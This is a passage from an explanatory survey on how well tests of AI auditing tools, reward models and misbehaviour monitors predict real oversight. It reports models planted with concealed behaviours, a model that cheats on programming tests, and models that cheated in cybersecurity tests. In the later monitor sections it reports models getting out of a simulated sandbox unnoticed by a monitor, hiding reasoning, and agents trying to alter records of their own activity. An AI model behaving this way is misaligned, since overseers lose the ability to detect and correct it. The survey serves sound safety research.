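| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The winning tool leads because of its results on the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with weaker concealment and 82.6% on those with stronger concealment, which implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour reproduces similar documents when it continues raw text. The tool may therefore be relying on how the behaviour was planted, and this might not work for a behaviour that arose naturally.

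The "white-box" tools, which use activations, were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer into the words that the model would predict from it. The table shows the average uplift from these five tools in percentage points.

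| Behaviour planted with | Weaker concealment | Stronger concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

Some successes are not visible in the averages. On the document-trained model with weaker concealment, the agent found scepticism about regulating AI in one of 16 runs with plain chat, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. SAE latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. But scaffolded prefilling, which needs no activations, succeeded in 15 runs.

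### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the results of the agent using it. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three causes for it.

Agents often underuse good tools. Agents given plain text completion never called it in two-thirds of runs. The scaffolded version of that tool reliably reveals certain behaviours, but the agents found them in only about 15% of runs. When they used prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

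Noisy tools also distract agents from methods that work. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with plain chat. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which none of the models had been trained to show. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

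Finally, agents can see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given test cases. An SAE showed agents latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but they then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

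The gap also affects how researchers develop tools. Running the agent for every design decision would have cost too much, so the team tuned its tools on two cheaper tests:

- **Single-turn test:** a model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses.
- **Strong-evidence test:** a judge that knows the planted behaviour decides whether each piece of output points to it. The score is the share of models for which at least 10% of the output does.

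The team published the scores as charts and did not report how they correlate with the agent's success rates, so it is unclear how well either test predicts those rates. The match may be loose for three reasons. A judge that knows the answer doesn't have to think of the right hypothesis, which is the hardest step. For SAEs and activation oracles, the tests used activations from a single prompt ("What is your goal?"), while the agent saw output from 50 prompts. All 12 models used for tuning had the weaker concealment training, and white-box tools did better on such models than on those with stronger concealment.

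The team acknowledges that a more capable agent might narrow the gap. The team's success rates reflect both the tool and the one agent that used it, much as a word vector's results depended on the network that used it.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

AI researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a "model organism", after the animals, such as mice, that biologists study partly to learn about people. AuditBench suggests that the method of planting the behaviour matters. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using 61 small models of about a billion parameters each. The planted behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations.

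A model that shows a behaviour more often is easier to catch with any tool. The researchers therefore adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference model. Six of their seven training methods add the behaviour to a finished model, as most studies do. The seventh, "integrated" training, alters some of the data from the model's original preference training, in which it learns which of two answers is better. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

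They also trained 96 "students" to imitate the outputs of models that already had a behaviour. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour.

| Model | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models, on average | 41.1% |
| Models with integrated training | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models, on average | 16.3% |
| Students of finished models that got the behaviour through preference training | 6.0% |

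A researcher could therefore report that the oracle works well or that it hardly works, depending on how the test models were made. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to audit. The rankings changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model, although models made with integrated training were usually among the hardest to audit. Mixing unrelated data into the training is a common way to make auditing harder, but it did not do so reliably. In eight comparisons using an activation oracle, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four.

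Szablewski and colleagues suggest that finished models are easy to read partly because the added training data have an unnatural style. A student learns only from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it does not pick up that style. This makes students a harder test, but not necessarily a more realistic one. The argument for integrated training is that it resembles real training, while students are mainly an easy way to make the behaviour harder to find.

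The training can also damage the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models from an earlier study that follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked. Asking a model to explain itself is the simplest alternative to an interpretability tool, and it works less well on models damaged in this way.

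Damage can also make tools look worse. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed more about the behaviour when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Wang and colleagues planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, in 163 models, and the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. A relative of the logit lens revealed more in models with a racial bias if they had kept more medical knowledge (0.49), but less in models with a gender bias if they had kept more of their ability to chat (−0.40). These are only correlations, and they don't suggest a simple way to correct for damage.

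They recommend reducing the damage by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one model with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 restored some of the model's medical accuracy without making the bias appear less often. They also advise against mixing in general chat data, because it changed the style of the models' reasoning. Their measures of realism are proxies, as they note, and a researcher could make a model score well on all of them without making it realistic.

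### Behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers who do not plant a behaviour can instead check a tool's answers against explanations that human experts have published, as Haklay and colleagues did with their agent for explaining the parts of language models. The agent's explanations matched the experts' fairly well on six tasks, but the experts were not always right. They had described one part of a small model as attending to the previous token, but across 150 new examples that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

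The agent could also have reached a correct answer without learning anything from its tools. Its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published findings and could guess others from superficial clues. The agent made about 14 tool calls for each part it explained, yet did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go.

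In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) obtained their answers by experiment instead. (Karvonen also led the work on SAEBench.) Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and an AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

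In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed max and min to a and b, so the original names had apparently misled it.

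The test turns each edit into a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change is 50 points or more and false if it is 15 or less. Here the rate fell from 87% to 3%, a change of 83 points before rounding, so the claim is true. The researchers leave out edits with changes between 15 and 50 points, where chance could easily decide the label. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of

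√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.13

or 13 points. A real change of 30 points could therefore easily be measured as 20 or 40. The false claims are plausible too, because they come from edits that the investigator had thought worth trying.

An agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also call an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE up to five times. The table shows the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma with each of three models as the agent.

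| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved performance, and two made Gemini perform worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help.

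The tools changed the agent's answers, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With an NLA, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, because it became more likely to conclude that an edit would have no effect. In one earlier run, Gemma had filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, xqc, that the user had never mentioned, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

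The underlying difficulty is that the tools describe what is present but seldom identify causes. The NLA's descriptions identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims about Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with auditing games. In an auditing game, a planted behaviour can show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and the agent only has to notice it. In ordinary use, the cause is usually something in the prompt, which the agent can read for itself.

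### Why this test is also a proxy

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without an interpretability tool, by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. Developers want these tools for questions they cannot check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that any test of explanations needs known answers, so it must use cases where the tool is unnecessary. They chose questions of the same form as the ones developers want answered, about why a model did something unusual, and they consider failure on these a bad sign for the harder cases.

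How bad a sign this is depends on whether the two kinds of question have similar causes. The researchers kept only behaviours with a clear cause that a prompt edit could isolate, and a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested may not have such a cause. They also barred the agent from steering the model or changing its activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. The result therefore applies only to tools that read activations.

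Interpretability tools could help by suggesting explanations, even if they don't help users choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four published cases in which researchers had used an NLA to find out why a model behaved oddly. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the case for using NLAs as a source of ideas, although four cases are few, and Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. They accept that a tool may still be useful for scanning many conversations to find behaviour worth explaining.

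### Better reconstruction, worse auditing

Developers could try to make NLAs more useful by training them longer. Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using NLAs for Qwen3-8B. The describing model first learns from examples written by another language model. It then goes through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning that reward accurate reconstruction of the activation.

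Several of their tests imitate parts of an audit. In one, Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen chooses the marked answer, an auditor would want to know whether the mark misled it. The researchers find out by asking the question again without the mark, and a judge has to decide from the NLA's description whether the mark misled Qwen. Other tests check whether the descriptions reveal a writer's age or native language, the period of a book, a secret word that the model has been trained to hide, or the method it used to solve a maths problem.

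Every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the scores for maths methods and historical periods fell. The scores for the misleading mark and writers' ages stayed roughly flat, while the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words. A developer who watched only the reward would have kept training and lost some of the information an auditor needs. Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations, each of which fits some of the tests.

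The activations may not contain the information, which could explain why neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved the scores. The misleading mark and CHIVE both concern what the model would have done with a different prompt, and the tools gave no uplift on CHIVE either. Even Claude Opus 4.8 was much worse at judging a writer's age from the text than at judging the other two attributes, so Qwen may not know the writer's age.

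A better explanation for the falling scores is that the activations contain the information but the training does not reward descriptions for including it. A description can help to rebuild an activation by repeating the text that produced it. In one variant, which describes 12 neighbouring activations together, the descriptions contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A model that received only the last 12 tokens of the text could explain 64% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 80% for the variant. Copying could therefore produce most of the score without giving an auditor any new information. Bazzani and Mossing do not yet consider this a major problem, because the variant did about as well as the ordinary NLA on most of their tests.

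The remaining possibility is that the training does reward the information, but the NLA needs longer to learn to report it. This fits the secret-word results, and more training would help there. Fixing the falling scores would require a different training objective.

Changing the objective can cause new problems. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, but mainly because they had become vague. Adding this reward only for a final 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere.

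Their tests do show some uplift, since Qwen was usually better at identifying a writer's age or native language, or a book's period, from the NLA's descriptions than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would gain less from the descriptions.

### What an activation oracle can miss

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that an oracle trained on the activations of the model being investigated gave worse results than other oracles, the opposite of what an auditor might expect. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word, such as *leaf* or *moon*, without revealing it. They then asked three kinds of oracle for the word. The results below are for models trained only on the secret-word task.

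| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word found | Word or a close associate found |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Simple probes could still detect the missing word inside the oracle, so the information was there but did not appear in its answers. One plausible reason is that a word present throughout the training data does not help the oracle tell one correct answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

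The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the word. These models were harder for every oracle, and training an oracle on the matching model still gave no reliable advantage. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it, especially if the oracle was trained on that same model. A probe that checks whether the activations contain the information would not reveal this fault, because the fault lies in how the oracle answers.

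### Explanations for human analysts

Studies with human users are rarer. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. A model gave each case a risk score, and the reviewers decided whether the case was risky. The explanations were Shapley values, which divide a score among the facts that went into it. Models of this kind are much simpler than language models, but auditors face the same question of whether explanations help the people who use them.

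A fact's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over every order in which the facts could be added. Suppose a model gives a payment a risk score of 10 with no facts about it, 30 with only the amount, 20 with only the country, and 60 with both. The amount adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 30. The country adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values add up to 50, the full rise from 10 to 60.

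The method has several versions because a model usually cannot leave a fact out and needs a substitute, such as an average amount or amounts drawn from other payments. The researchers compared eight versions in an otherwise identical display, along with a control that had no explanation. They accounted for each case's difficulty and each reviewer's experience.

None of the versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation, with no statistically significant differences, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Confidence rose more clearly, with the odds of a higher rating up to 1.58 times those without an explanation. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, because people who feel surer without being more accurate may check less.

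Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether standard intrinsic scores predicted the reviewers' reactions. One score measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain when the most important facts are removed. Another measures sparsity, or how far an explanation concentrates on a few facts. Many researchers assume that sparser explanations are easier to understand. No score was positively associated with how clear the reviewers found an explanation or how confident they felt, and reviewers tended to be less confident when explanations were sparser. Higher confidence came without a measurable gain in accuracy, so it would not have been a good sign anyway.

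## Do test scores for reward models and monitors predict better oversight?

Test scores for reward models predict fairly well which one will pick the best of several answers, but not which one will train the best language model. Monitors, which flag suspected misbehaviour, can score well on tests even when nearly all their alarms are false. Scores from older models also may not hold for newer ones, which can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning and often suspect they are being tested.

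### How developers score reward models

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The usual method turns the difference between two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

P(answer 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r₁ − r₂)</sup>)

If a reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 1.0, it gives the first a 0.73 probability of being the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the answers marked as better.

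The standard test score, pairwise accuracy, is intrinsic. It is the share of new pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. With PPO, a common algorithm for this, the reward model scores new answers that the language model writes throughout training. An extrinsic evaluation measures how good the selected answers or the trained model are.

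Evaluating a reward model by the model trained with it through RLHF is expensive, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that it is noisy, because the result also depends on the algorithm, its settings and the computing power used. People also tend to judge the trained model by their own approval, the same standard that shaped the reward model. If they like confident but wrong answers, neither the training nor the evaluation will reveal the problem.

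### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for a cheaper substitute for training a language model with each reward model and testing the result. They had nine reward models score the same 128,000 answers and used each one's preferences to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and a few unmodified models.

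The trained copies scored between 1172 and 1216, and the original model scored 1178. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of 44 points means users would prefer the best copy to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored below the original, though by less than the margin of error. One of those four was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

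A reward model's accuracy at picking the answer humans preferred from a pair was the best predictor of these ratings. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall. They also checked whether each reward model ranked 20 well-known language models in the same order as human voters, but this had almost no correlation with the ratings. A reward model's results on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a language model in training can exploit any weakness.

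Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones was less informative. Averaged over five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions, it had a rank correlation of about 0.44 with the ratings. For example, the 20-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model scored higher on this average than the 7-billion version, 0.63 to 0.60, but the smaller version produced the better language model, rated 1204 against 1173. That difference in ratings is well outside the margin of error.

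Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. But Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left it few differences to predict. The positive results also need caution, because with nine reward models a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant even if it is the only one tested, and the researchers compared dozens of combinations of metric and prompt type.

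### Selecting answers is easier to predict than training

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human votes by letting one reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each of the ten in turn served as the "golden" model, whose scores counted as the truth, while the other nine were imperfect copies. They measured how much of the possible improvement a copy delivered:

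share of improvement = (J<sub>copy</sub> − J<sub>start</sub>) / (J<sub>gold</sub> − J<sub>start</sub>)

J is the average golden score of a language model's answers. It is measured before optimisation, after optimisation with the copy, and after optimisation with the golden model. If these averages are 2, 5 and 6, optimising with the copy achieved three-quarters of the improvement achieved with the golden model.

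The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still gave quite different results. These conditions also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because all ten reward models came from the same base model and differed only in how many of their labels were wrong.

A reward model's accuracy on one kind of prompt did not always predict results on the same kind well. On mathematics, accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results. On safety prompts, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.53. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO training on one kind of prompt affects the answers to others, which cannot happen in best-of-N, where the reward model only picks from finished answers.

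The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), whose benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 sampling results on seven other tests. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-N gains in programming and mathematics.

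Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. It averaged 54.1 before this training. The table below shows six of the 17 reward models. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared within each column but not between the two.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
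|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the top row has the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at selecting answers, but training with it barely improved the language model. Across all 17, the rank correlation between benchmark score and result is 0.79 for best-of-16 and −0.04 for PPO.

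The main cause was a mismatch between the reward model and the language model. Three reward models were trained from Llama 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and two were trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO training. All five had high benchmark scores, but they gave worse PPO results than every well-matched reward model except three that were deliberately spoiled. The remaining nine reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark could therefore identify very bad reward models but not rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using that reward model directly.

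Wen and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, which is to measure accuracy on answers written by the language model that the developer plans to train. This raised accuracy's correlation with PPO results from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered its correlation with best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two helped a little in both cases.

These studies measured users' preferences, correct answers and agreement with another reward model. None tested whether a higher-scoring reward model makes a language model less likely to deceive its users or misuse its access, so they are only indirect evidence about oversight.

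### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy depends on which answer it scores higher, but not on how much higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the size of the difference matters for training. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a language model is likely to write, the scores provide little signal for training, and it progresses slowly.

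Suppose a language model answers every prompt with A or B, each half the time, and A is always better. Reward model X gives A 0.51 and B 0.49, so its accuracy is 100%. Reward model Y gives the better answer 1 and the worse one 0 on nine prompts out of ten, but gets the tenth the wrong way round, so its accuracy is 90%. In a simple model with one adjustable number per prompt, the push towards answer A is

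push = p × (1 − p) × (r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)

where p is the current probability of A. For X the push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005. For Y it is 0.25 on nine prompts and −0.25 on the tenth, an average of 0.20. At first, the less accurate reward model therefore improves the average answer 40 times as fast. X would produce the better model in the end, because Y teaches the wrong answer to a tenth of the prompts, but a developer with a limited budget might never get that far.

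Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the answers the language model is likely to write. In the example it is 0.0001 for X and 0.25 for Y. They proved that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

variance<sup>−1/3</sup>

so a reward variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer, other things being equal.

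A developer could fix the example by multiplying all of X's scores by 50. Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them for this reason. But rescaling does not help if a reward model uses most of its range on answers that the language model hardly ever writes. It might give gibberish a very low score and all fluent answers nearly the same high one. The same reward model could separate a weak language model's answers well and a strong one's badly, and no score computed without the language model can reflect this difference.

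The proofs about which reward model makes training faster apply to a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. Experiments on real language models with up to 8 billion parameters supported the conclusions. In some cases, training with an imperfect reward model worked better than training with the true reward, because the imperfect one spread its scores for the answers more widely. Low variance in scores might also explain why the mismatched reward models in *RewardBench 2* did badly, but Malik and colleagues did not test this.

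*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of reward model accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they are likely to cause. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but some mistakes do no harm in training and a few even help. The new versions usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the results of RLHF on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

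### When optimisation goes too far

A small error rate can also matter more as the search for high-scoring answers gets more thorough. Suppose 30% of a language model's answers are good, 69% are bad in ordinary ways, and 1% are bad but exploit a flaw that makes the reward model score them above everything else. The reward model otherwise makes no mistakes. It correctly orders a good and a bad answer 69 times out of 70, which is an accuracy of 98.6%. Best-of-N sampling returns a good answer if the N candidates include at least one good answer and no exploit, which has a probability of

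0.99<sup>N</sup> − 0.69<sup>N</sup>

| Candidates (N) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good answer | 30% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

Adding candidates helps at first because a good answer is more likely to be among them, but it eventually does harm because an exploit is also more likely. The reward model's average score for the chosen answer never falls as candidates are added, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the harm.

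Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as the standard of true quality, trained others to imitate it, and optimised answers against the imitations. For best-of-N, the change in true quality followed the formula

d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1) / N)

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from what the language model would ordinarily write, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. Quality rises until d reaches α / (2β) and then falls.

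Accuracy is a poor predictor of where true quality begins to fall. When Wen and colleagues drew such curves for their own reward models, true quality hardly fell with one golden model, but with another it fell for nearly every imitation, including some with about the same accuracy. Frick and colleagues found the same problem on a set of programming tasks, where many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew towards 32.

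### What AUROC measures in a monitor

Developers often test monitors, like probes, by their AUC, also called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a monitor, this is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. Suppose two bad transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad transcript scores higher in five of the six possible bad-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

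This is much like the pairwise accuracy of a reward model, except that the pairs come from the whole collection. A reward model only has to order answers to the same prompt, but a monitor needs a threshold that works for every transcript, because its user has to decide which ones to block or inspect.

The curve in the name shows what happens as the user moves the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that nobody could afford to use, so two monitors with the same AUROC can differ completely in practice:

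- Monitor A gives 90% of the bad cases a higher score than any harmless case, and the other 10% a lower score than any harmless case.
- Monitor B places every bad case below the most suspicious tenth of the harmless cases and above the rest.

Monitors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the user can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, monitor A catches 90% of the harmful ones and monitor B catches none.

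Frick and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well their reward models separated correct from incorrect answers. Among the scores based on correctness, AUROC correlated best with users' votes. This is consistent with the example, because training uses comparisons between answers of every quality, while a monitor's user cares mainly about the few most suspicious transcripts.

### Rare misbehaviour and false alarms

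Even a monitor that does well at a sensible threshold can produce mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are bad, and a monitor flags 95% of the bad ones and 1% of the others. It would flag 95 bad transcripts and 9,999 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged transcripts are bad, or about one in 106. At five minutes each, people would need 841 hours to check all the flagged transcripts. Yet this monitor has an AUROC of at least 0.94. On a test set with 100 bad and 100 harmless transcripts, it would flag 95 bad ones and one harmless one, so 99% of the flagged transcripts would be bad.

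For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless transcripts. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless transcripts, one can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. To confirm a rate this low, the developer would therefore need to test the monitor on more than 30,000 harmless transcripts that resemble those in actual use.

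A second check can help. If another monitor with the same error rates examined the flagged transcripts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, about 90 bad and 100 harmless transcripts would still be flagged. But two monitors built from similar language models probably make some of the same mistakes. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and the experiment with fraud analysts suggests that explaining each alarm might not make their decisions more accurate.

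The same arithmetic applies to probes that read activations. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, so on average 0.1% of harmless prompts score higher than a harmful one. Among a million prompts, about 1,000 harmless ones would come before an average harmful prompt in the review queue. Deception probes, which are trained to distinguish lies from honest answers, have a further problem because they need known lies for training and testing. These are usually lies that researchers have requested or provoked, and they may differ from the ones an overseer most wants to catch.

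Once a monitor is in use, its misses are also hard to count, because nobody has labelled the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had this problem when it used a language model to look for cheating in tests of cybersecurity skills. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that the reported rates of cheating are lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models did not solve the problem, because they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. AISI found that they often presented it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

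### Do monitor scores carry over to new models?

Developers now commonly have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes while working. A monitor's test score measures how well it works on the models in the test. How well it works on another model depends partly on that model's monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it works as intended.

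*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended this kind of monitoring as a promising addition to other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might stop working as developers change how they build models. AISI has since tested unreleased models for the properties that this monitoring relies on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

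Models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

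In another experiment, AISI used a monitor that read only actions while models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer, unidentified model did so in 32%.

The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused the task. Those were 64% of the total, so the model got out of the sandbox unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% also combines two abilities, getting out of the sandbox and not raising an alarm, so it could rise because a model has become better at the task, even if the monitor still catches the same share of successful attempts. The outcome is equally bad for an overseer, but only a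 fall in the detection rate would mean that the monitor has become less effective.

The monitor did better on harder tasks, catching nearly every case when getting out required the most complex actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

Developers' own reports support this. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their own activity, although they openly described this in their reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

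### When a model suspects a test

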